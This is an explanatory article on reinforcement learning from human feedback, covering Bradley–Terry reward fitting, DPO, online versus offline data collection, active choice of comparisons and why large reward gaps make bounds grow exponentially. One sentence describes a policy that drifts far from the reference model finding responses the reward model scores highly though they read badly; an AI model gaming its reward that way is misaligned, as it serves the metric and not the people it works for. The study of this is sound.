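# Choosing comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback: active data collection and the exponential cost of a large reward range

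## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and what a label buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The training procedure uses many of these comparisons to estimate a numerical score of quality, called the reward, and then adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Annotation takes time and money, so many researchers study how to get the same improvement from fewer comparisons.

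*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward that a designer specifies in advance, but specifying a reward for "a helpful answer" is nearly impossible. Comparisons avoid this problem, and they are also much easier to give than demonstrations, since an annotator can recognise the better of two proofs or poems without being able to write either.

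A prompt $x$ is the text that a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text that the model returns. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model, which gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy from which training starts, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate a comparison with a case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not how much better the answer was.

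### From choices to a reward

To get from choices to scores, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 27 labels in 100 favor the worse one. With equal rewards, each response is equally likely to win. A reward gap of 3 raises the better response's probability to 95%, but a gap of 6 raises it only to 99.8%. This flattening, called saturation, causes much of the trouble in the theory.

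Adding 10 to both rewards changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The model also assumes that all annotators share one reward function. Liu and his co-authors describe refinements that multiply the reward gap by a reliability coefficient for each annotator, or give different people different rewards, but most guarantees on how many labels a method needs are based on the simple version.

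Fitting the reward is a standard exercise in maximum likelihood: choose the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\ell(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the candidate reward function scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 lower. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. For language models, engineers usually take a pretrained network, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it on the comparisons.

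Some comparisons add less information than others, even when no one is actively selecting them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, sped up collection by having annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These overlapped so much that when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

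### From a reward to a policy

The second stage trains the policy to earn a high estimated reward $\hat r$. Maximising it without restraint would be a mistake, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what annotators saw, and a policy that moves far enough away will find responses that score well and read badly. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

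$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

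The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, with a reward gap of 1, and the reference model produces the better one 10% of the time, the optimal policy produces it 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model, and the theory of exploration is mostly about this case.

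For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible text. Early systems approximated the solution with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and nudges the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both the sum and the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

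$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry probabilities involve only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, that term cancels. Substituting what remains into the maximum-likelihood loss produces the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\min_{\pi}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

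This is the same logistic fit as before, except that the policy now also serves as the reward model. Training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger update the more the implicit reward favors the loser. If the loser's implicit reward is 3 higher than the winner's, the comparison gets weight 0.95. If it is 3 lower, the weight is only 0.05, so a label that confirms a confident prediction barely changes the model.

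### Fixed datasets and the online loop

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates pairs of responses, annotators label them once, and training runs on that fixed dataset. This is offline RLHF. Its weakness is that nobody labels the kinds of response the reference model rarely or never produces.

Online RLHF alternates between labelling and training. In each round, the procedure receives a prompt and generates two responses, an annotator marks the better one, and the procedure updates the policy on all the comparisons collected so far. In the simplest version, the current policy generates both responses. In other versions, the second response comes from another source, such as the reference model, and the policy that generates it is called the sampler. Iterative DPO runs the same loop with large batches instead of single comparisons.

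Iterative methods tend to beat offline ones on benchmarks, and fresh data may be only part of the reason. Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* and identified a different key factor, the explicit preference model that iterative pipelines usually add to supply the labels. Plain offline DPO has no such model.

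Collecting feedback online, on the policy's own output, does not guarantee informative data or progress. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term passive exploration for a loop that samples from the current policy and relies on chance to find anything new. It proves that this can fail even with one prompt and two responses. Online DPO may never try the better response if the reference model gives it a small enough probability. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. This is a worst-case result, and real reference models may well give the better response a higher probability.

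Active exploration means intervening in the loop so that the labels carry more information. The word "active" covers three separate decisions, which papers often combine.

- **Which prompt to use.** A prompt to which every response is equally good teaches nothing, whatever pair the annotator sees. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, before it looks at any pair.
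- **Which pair of candidate responses to label.** Generating text is cheap next to human judgement, so a system can produce many candidates and send only two to the annotator. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use uncertainty estimates for this and propose two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties instead.
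- **Which policy should generate the responses.** Xie and his co-authors change this one, by adding to the DPO loss a bonus that pushes the policy towards responses it would otherwise seldom produce.

The distinction matters because doing one well does not make up for doing another badly. A selection rule cannot pick a response that no policy has generated, and even when a policy may generate hundreds of novel responses, someone still has to decide which two the annotator should compare. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) accordingly reviews exploration in response generation and active selection of comparisons as separate lines of work. Liu and his co-authors also choose which annotator to ask, since some people's labels track the underlying reward more closely than others'.

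### Counting labels

Theorists compare methods by their sample complexity, the number of labeled comparisons a method needs to guarantee, with high probability, a policy whose suboptimality is below a chosen $\varepsilon$. The suboptimality of a policy $\pi$ is how much lower its expected reward is than that of $\pi^\star$, the policy with the highest expected reward. Some papers, including Xie and colleagues', also count the KL penalty in suboptimality. For small enough $\beta$, a bound of that kind converts into one on reward alone.

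Proofs about online methods usually go through regret, the loss that builds up while learning is under way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use two versions. Reward regret adds up the suboptimality of the policies over all $T$ rounds:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{r}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y^\star) - r(x,y_t)\big],$$

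where $y^\star$ comes from the best policy and $y_t$ from the policy of round $t$. Preference regret measures the loss in wins against the sampler, whose response is $y'$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^\star \succ y' \mid x) - P(y_t \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the best policy's responses always have reward 2, the current policy's have reward 1, and the sampler's have reward 0. Each round then adds 1 to the reward regret but only $\sigma(2) - \sigma(1) \approx 0.15$ to the preference regret, because the current policy beats the sampler 73% of the time and the best policy would do so 88% of the time.

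A regret bound also limits the number of labels needed to find a good policy. Suppose the loop runs for $T$ rounds and returns one of its $T$ policies at random. The expected suboptimality of that policy is the average over the rounds, $\mathrm{Reg}_r(T)/T$. If reward regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, this average is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ once $T = C^2/\varepsilon^2$. Each round uses one comparison, so $T$ is also the number of labels. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels; either halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling $C$ raises it to 40,000. The same argument applied to preference regret yields a policy that beats the sampler almost as often as the best policy would, which is a weaker guarantee if the sampler is easy to beat.

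The cost of 10,000 labels depends heavily on who provides them. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, so 10,000 would have taken them about a month. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled sample at about $1.30, estimated from the reported costs of one earlier crowdwork project. It puts the cost of a helpfulness sample that language models generate and label themselves at roughly one cent. In the paper's experiments, the synthetic data matched or beat the human data at every budget where both were tried, although a language model also judged the results.

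Using fewer labels therefore matters most where no cheap substitute is good enough. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and professional experience for code. More than 6,400 people worked on the project. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* points out that a single label in medicine may require expert knowledge and careful judgement, and that hurrying the experts lowers the quality of their labels.

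## Why a large reward gap makes a comparison uninformative

A label helps to pin down a reward only if a different reward would have made a different label likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this depends on the slope of the logistic function at the true reward gap $\Delta$ between the two responses. Differentiating $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma'(\Delta) = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{(1+e^{-\Delta})^2} = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

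For large $\Delta$, the denominator is close to 1, so the slope is close to $e^{-\Delta}$. Each extra unit of reward gap then divides the slope by about 2.7.

| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Better response wins | Poorer response wins | Slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$ | $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 time in 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 time in 3.7 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 1 time in 149 | 0.0066 | 150 |
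| 10 | 99.9955% | 1 time in 22,000 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The last column equals $e^{\Delta} + 2 + e^{-\Delta}$ exactly. When the gap is large, this is almost the same as the number of comparisons per upset, where an upset is a win for the worse response.

Once a reward model ranks a pair correctly and with confidence, further labels on that pair do little to correct its estimate of the reward gap, even if that estimate is badly wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this effect of saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. For example, a model that estimates a gap of 7 when the true gap is 10 predicts that the better response wins 99.91% of the time instead of 99.995%, so it predicts almost the same labels. In DPO, a label that confirms an estimated gap of 10 gets a training weight of only 0.000045. A label that contradicts it gets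 a weight close to 1, but if the true gap is also 10, this happens once in 22,000 comparisons.

### From win probabilities to rewards

Labels reveal how often one response beats another, and the learner has to work back from that frequency to a reward gap. Write $p$ for the true win probability and $\hat p = \sigma(\hat\Delta)$ for the one implied by an estimated gap $\hat\Delta$. For small errors, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line with slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$, so

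$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \approx \frac{|\hat p - p|}{\sigma'(\Delta)}.$$

Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor in earlier RLHF guarantees to this division. An error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 at a gap of 0 and 0.15 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 10 the straight-line approximation fails, because every gap above 6.9 gives a win probability within 0.001 of the true one.

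A guarantee that has to hold for every pair must allow for the flattest part of the curve, which leads to the constant

$$\kappa = \max_{|\Delta| \le R_{\max}} \frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)} = e^{R_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-R_{\max}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is called the "inverse curvature" because $\sigma'(\Delta)$ is also the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the gap. Where this derivative is nearly zero, the loss is almost flat, so reward functions that disagree about the gap fit the labels about equally well. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that rewards between −5 and 5 already give a $\kappa$ above 22,000. Doubling that range raises $\kappa$ to about 485 million.

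Labels become less noisy as the gap grows, so dividing by the slope alone overstates the effect of saturation. The observed win frequency over $n$ comparisons has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma'(\Delta)/n}$. Dividing this by $\sigma'(\Delta)$ gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)}$ for the gap itself. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes $4/\sigma'(\Delta)$ comparisons, which is 16 for responses with equal rewards and about 88,000 for responses whose rewards differ by 10. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$, not its square, and this difference matters for the early bounds. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, likewise note that for rewards built from many features, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate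 can grow without limit as the slope at the true parameters goes to zero.

### A weak opponent, worked through

A prompt has three responses. A has reward 11, B has reward 10, and a weak response W has reward 0. The learner is given the reward gap between A and W, but must use labels to determine whether B is as good as A or worse by 1. How many labels does it need?

The answer depends on how different the labels would look under the two hypotheses. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the true win probability $p$ first and the rival's prediction $q$ second:

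$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

On average, each label raises the log-likelihood of the true hypothesis relative to the rival's by this amount. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by about 2.7, and three nats multiply them by about 20.

If the annotator only compares B with W, B wins with probability $\sigma(10) = 0.9999546$ if it is worse than A and $\sigma(11) = 0.9999833$ if it is equal to A. The two terms of the divergence are about $-2.87\times10^{-5}$ and $4.54\times10^{-5}$, so each comparison yields $1.67\times10^{-5}$ nats, and it takes about 60,000 comparisons to get one nat. If the annotator compares A with B instead, A wins with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ if B is worse and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ if they are equal. The divergence is then 0.111 nats, so it takes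 about 9 comparisons to get one nat.

Almost all of the evidence in the first case comes from upsets, where W beats B. In 60,000 comparisons, W should beat B about 2.7 times if B is 10 better than W, and about once if B is 11 better. B should win the other 59,997 or so under either hypothesis. At the $1.30 per human label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, a nat of evidence costs about $78,000 from comparisons against W and $12 from direct comparisons.

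The number of comparisons needed falls quickly as the opponent improves. Gaining one nat of information takes about 410 comparisons against a response whose reward is 5 below B's, but about 25 against one whose reward is 2 below. An opponent can therefore be useful even if it is worse than A, as long as it is close enough to win sometimes.

A learner confined to W needs exponentially many comparisons whatever estimator it uses, because the divergence limits how much any procedure can learn from the labels. Against an opponent $g$ below B, the divergence is roughly $e^{-(g+1)}$. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against the common practice of using the reference model as the sampler. Once the policy is much better than the reference model, it wins nearly every comparison whether or not its response is the best available, so the labels no longer indicate how to improve it.

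Mistaking B for the best response adds 1 to the reward regret in every round but only 0.00003 to the preference regret against W.

A learner free to choose its opponents can compare A with B directly, so the calculation does not show that such a learner needs a number of labels exponential in the reward range. Some policy must first have produced both A and B, however, and the learner does not know in advance which responses make strong opponents. Still, it takes only a few labels to discover that B is far better than W, and B can then be the next opponent. Chen and colleagues' method builds on this by replacing the sampler as the policy improves.

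### Large gaps and real annotators

Chen and colleagues give questions with a unique correct solution as the typical case of a large reward gap. A correct proof beats a wrong one nearly every time, and under the Bradley–Terry model a win probability near 1 requires a large gap. If a response wins with probability $p$, its reward exceeds the other response's by $\Delta = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 4.6 when it wins 99% of the time and 6.9 when it wins 99.9% of the time. At a gap of 10, annotators would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons.

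Few annotators are that reliable. They misread questions and click the wrong button, and some of these mistakes happen no matter how obvious the answer is. Suppose an annotator picks at random on one pair in 50 and otherwise follows the model exactly. Half of those random picks are wrong, which is a careless error on 1% of pairs, so no response can win more than 99% of the time.

Whether annotator carelessness eases or worsens saturation depends on what the reward represents. If the reward only has to reproduce the observed win rates, carelessness caps every gap at 4.6 and $\kappa$ at about 100, which is inconvenient but manageable. Sincere disagreement also limits the gap. If one annotator in 20 prefers the response that the rest reject, the fitted gap is 2.9.

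If the reward is meant to measure quality alone and careless errors are noise, the problem is much worse. In the example above, getting a nat of evidence from comparing B with W would take about 25 million comparisons instead of 60,000, because W would win by accident in one pair in 100, and these wins would far outnumber its genuine upsets. Comparing A with B directly would take 9.4 comparisons instead of 9. The standard fitting procedure has no term for careless errors, so from comparisons with W alone it would place both A and B about 4.6 above W and be unable to separate them.

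The exponential rate depends on an assumption that can barely be tested with labels. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) describes an annotator who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If they are Gaussian, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the slope falls roughly like $e^{-\Delta^2/4}$. With the errors in their standard form, the two models nearly agree when the gap is small. At a gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 76% under Thurstone–Mosteller. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in a trillion under Thurstone–Mosteller.

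No dataset of human labels is large or clean enough to show which model is right when the reward gap is that large. Under both models, comparisons with a large gap provide little information, and this holds even when annotators are careless. The exact factor $e^{R_{\max}}$ is a less reliable forecast of how many labels a real project needs.

### How κ entered the bounds

The factor came into this literature from bandit theory. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy payoff for that option only. In the simplest theory, the expected payoff is a weighted sum of the option's features, with unknown weights $\theta^\star$. In *Parametric Bandits* (2010), Filippi, Cappé and colleagues extended the theory to payoffs such as clicks, where a curve like $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Such problems are called generalized linear bandits.

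For the logistic curve, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma'(\xi_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}\Big)\,(\hat\theta - \theta^\star) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i .$$

The vector $z_i$ holds the features of the $i$-th choice, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random part of its outcome, and $\xi_i$ lies between its true and estimated scores. The matrix on the left adds up the information from all past choices, weighting each by its slope. Filippi and colleagues assumed that the slope is at least some $c > 0$ for every option and all admissible weights. Replacing each slope with $c$ bounds the estimation error, but introduces a factor of $1/c$ into the bound. With $d$ features, the regret after $T$ rounds is then of order $d\sqrt{T}/c$, up to logarithmic factors.

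This step is valid but crude. If a single possible score of 10 sets $c$ at 0.000045, the proof uses that slope for every past choice, even those where the true slope was near 0.25. Filippi and colleagues found that the exploration bonus from their proof worked poorly at moderate sample sizes, so their experiments used a smaller one that grows with $1/\sqrt{c}$ instead of $1/c$. They justified the smaller bonus with a large-sample argument, and its square-root dependence matches that of the standard error of a single gap.

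Li and colleagues later weakened the assumption to require a lower bound on the slope only for weights within distance 1 of the true ones, but their regret bound still contains $d\sqrt{T}/c$.

Dueling bandits extended the bandit setting to comparisons. The learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Saha observed in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) that a duel between options with features $x$ and $y$ is a generalized linear payoff with features $x - y$. The estimation theory for such payoffs therefore applies to duels, including its slope factor.

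The rule that ordinary bandit algorithms use to choose options does not work for choosing comparisons. They seek the highest expected payoff, so if the payoff is a win for the first option, they would settle on comparing the best option with the worst, which is the most saturated pair available. Saha's first algorithm instead keeps a set of plausible winners and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. Bengs and colleagues' algorithm selects a promising option and then its strongest apparent competitor. Both algorithms measure uncertainty with a matrix that sums the $z_i z_i^{\top}$ without slope weights, so a comparison with a nearly certain outcome counts as much as a near-tie with the same feature difference.

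According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, both approaches have regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, where regret averages the shortfalls of the two options in each duel. Average regret therefore falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $(\kappa d/\varepsilon)^2$ comparisons. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a reward range of 1 gives about 260,000 comparisons, while a range of 10 gives nearly five trillion. Part of this increase comes from the proof technique. The analysis lets the slope shrink but keeps the noise fixed, so the number of comparisons grows as $\kappa^2$, whereas the number needed to estimate a single saturated gap grows only as $1/\sigma'$.

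Zhang and colleagues remark that earlier analyses often treated $\kappa$ as a benign constant. There were understandable reasons for this. The aim was to find how regret grows with the number of rounds and features, and $\kappa$ depends on neither once the reward range is fixed. In Saha's first theorem the factor appears in the full bound and disappears in the simplified one, which reads $O(d\sqrt{T}\log(T/(d\delta)))$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. When Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tabulated the existing results, they listed them as $d\sqrt{T}$ or $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ options, with no $\kappa$ at all. (Notation has not helped. Some papers, Saha's among them, use $\kappa$ for the smallest slope, so that the same factor appears as $1/\kappa$.)

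The lower bounds also encouraged researchers to ignore constant factors. Saha proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$ in this setting, and Bengs and colleagues showed that this holds even if only the better of the two options counts toward regret. An algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt{dT}$ is therefore considered optimal up to logarithmic factors, however large the constant.

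Some papers also keep the constant small by assuming a narrow range of rewards. Saha assumes scores between 0 and 1. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and keeps the slope factor explicit in the bound. With comparisons, unlike in many learning problems, rewards can't be rescaled to fit these ranges without loss, because the annotator's noise fixes the unit, so a gap of 1 always means a 73% win rate. Scores between 0 and 1 therefore imply that no option beats another more than 73% of the time, and rewards between −1 and 1 raise that limit to 88%. The corresponding values of $\kappa$ are about 5 and 9.5. Such limits could be reasonable for products in a catalogue, but they exclude comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one.

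Even under Saha's assumptions, the factor is not always small. The second, sharper algorithm in that paper starts by comparing randomly chosen pairs, and the number of these comparisons grows with the fourth power of the inverse slope. The theorem uses the smallest slope over all weights near the true ones, which can be as low as 0.018. At that slope, with the paper's constants, this phase alone takes more than 80 million comparisons.

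Sharper analyses of logistic bandits, starting in 2020, showed that the leading term of the bound need not grow with $\kappa$ when rewards are linear in known features. But the first guarantees for exploration with language models still included the exponential factor.

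## Choosing which comparisons to label, 2017–2024

Researchers developed the first rules for choosing comparisons in work on robots and video games, and later applied them to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Their system trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as the annotators would see, and showed them the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. When models trained on much the same labels disagree about a pair, those labels are probably not enough to predict which clip people would prefer.

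*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes the disagreement score as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the ensemble that predicts the first clip will win. With three models, this version of the score is 0 for a unanimous vote and 2/9 for any split vote, so it can't rank one split pair above another.

With 700 comparisons, the method of Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Their rule of choosing comparisons by disagreement accounts for only part of this result. To isolate its effect, the researchers replaced it with random choice, using a simulated annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They reported that the rule made performance worse in some tasks, and called it a crude approximation to the expected value of the information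 in each answer, which they would have preferred to use. Collecting all the labels at the start of training was clearly harmful. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

The researchers also allowed for careless annotators by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Under that assumption, no clip can win more than 95% of the time, and a single contradictory label can add at most 3 to the loss. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour, or 0.7 cents each, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion does not apply to expert judgements of long texts.

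### Reward uncertainty and answer noise

The outcome of a comparison can be hard to predict for two reasons. The learner's estimate of the reward may be uncertain (epistemic uncertainty), or the two responses may be so close in reward that annotators disagree, even if the estimate is accurate (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. After a thousand labels on two equally good responses, the learner can estimate that each wins about half the time, but it still can't predict the next label better than chance.

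In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues proposed maximum volume removal, an early query rule for robots that can favor questions whose answers teach the learner nothing. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes it as choosing the query that removes the most space from the set of possible reward parameters. The learner starts with a weight on each possible parameter vector and multiplies it by the probability of the observed answer under that vector. The removed volume is the total weight lost. If two trajectories are almost identical, every parameter vector gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half the volume, which is the most that a query can guarantee. But all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the learner gains no information. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) notes this failure, and according to *APReL* (2021), a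 software library for such methods, it motivated several of the later rules.

One of these rules maximises information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward parameters $\theta$. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the first response wins if the parameters are $\theta$, and $\bar p$ its average over the values of $\theta$ that are still plausible. The gain from the answer $o$ is

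$$I(\theta; o) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain if $\theta$ were known, so the difference is the part that asking can remove. Suppose that two reward functions are equally plausible:

| Pair | Predicted wins under each reward function | Uncertainty about the answer (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
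|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical responses | 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Winner in dispute | 95% and 5% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Winner clear, margin in dispute | 99.91% and 99.995% | 0.004 | 0.00024 |

The answers for the first two pairs are equally unpredictable, but only the second is worth collecting. An ensemble of reward models that votes on the winner can miss this difference, because small errors in the models also split the vote on near-ties. The last pair shows saturation. Its reward gap is 7 under one reward function and 10 under the other, and a label on it would give about 2,000 times less information about which function is right than a label on the second pair.

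*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain and volume removal using simulated users in four environments. Learning was faster with information gain. Volume removal worked much better when users could answer "about equal", as expected if its queries were often near-ties, but information gain still converged sooner.

### Measuring uncertainty from past comparisons

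For a language model, nobody can list the plausible reward functions and average over them. Theorists instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top\theta^\star$, where the vector $\phi(x,y)$ might come from the last hidden layer of a pretrained model. The reward gap of a pair then depends only on the difference of its feature vectors,

$$z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y'), \qquad r(x,y) - r(x,y') = z^\top\theta^\star.$$

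The learner adds up the past comparisons in a matrix,

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

usually called the covariance matrix. The small term $\lambda I$ makes $V$ invertible before there are any data. Each comparison makes $V$ larger in the direction of its own $z$. The uncertainty of a new pair is the length of its feature difference, measured with the inverse of this matrix:

$$\|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

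This formula comes from linear regression. If each comparison returned the reward gap plus noise of variance 1, the estimate of $\theta^\star$ would have covariance of about $V^{-1}$, and the estimated gap for a new pair would have standard error of about $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$.

Suppose responses have two features, correctness and brevity, and annotators have labelled 99 pairs that differ only in correctness, by one unit. With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another pair of the same kind, $z = (1,0)$, has uncertainty $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$. A pair that differs only in brevity, by one unit, $z = (0,1)$, has uncertainty 1.

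A hundredth label on correctness lowers the uncertainty about correctness from 0.1 to 0.0995 and leaves the uncertainty about brevity at 1. A first label on brevity lowers the uncertainty about brevity from 1 to 0.71. For a pair that differs by one unit in both features, the uncertainty stays at about 1.00 after the correctness label but falls to 0.71 after the brevity label. In the regression model, the information gain of a query is $\tfrac12\ln(1+\|z\|^2_{V^{-1}})$, which is 0.005 nats for the correctness label and 0.35 nats for the brevity label, about 70 times as much.

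$V$ does not depend on the labels, so a learner can plan its queries before anyone has answered one. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this property in an algorithm for tasks in which a policy takes a sequence of actions. The algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions, without any reward. Then it repeatedly finds the two policies whose expected trajectories differ most in the $V^{-1}$ norm and adds that difference to $V$. It runs all these pairs of policies before sending the trajectories to annotators, who can work in parallel without waiting for training. The same trajectories can be used to learn several different rewards.

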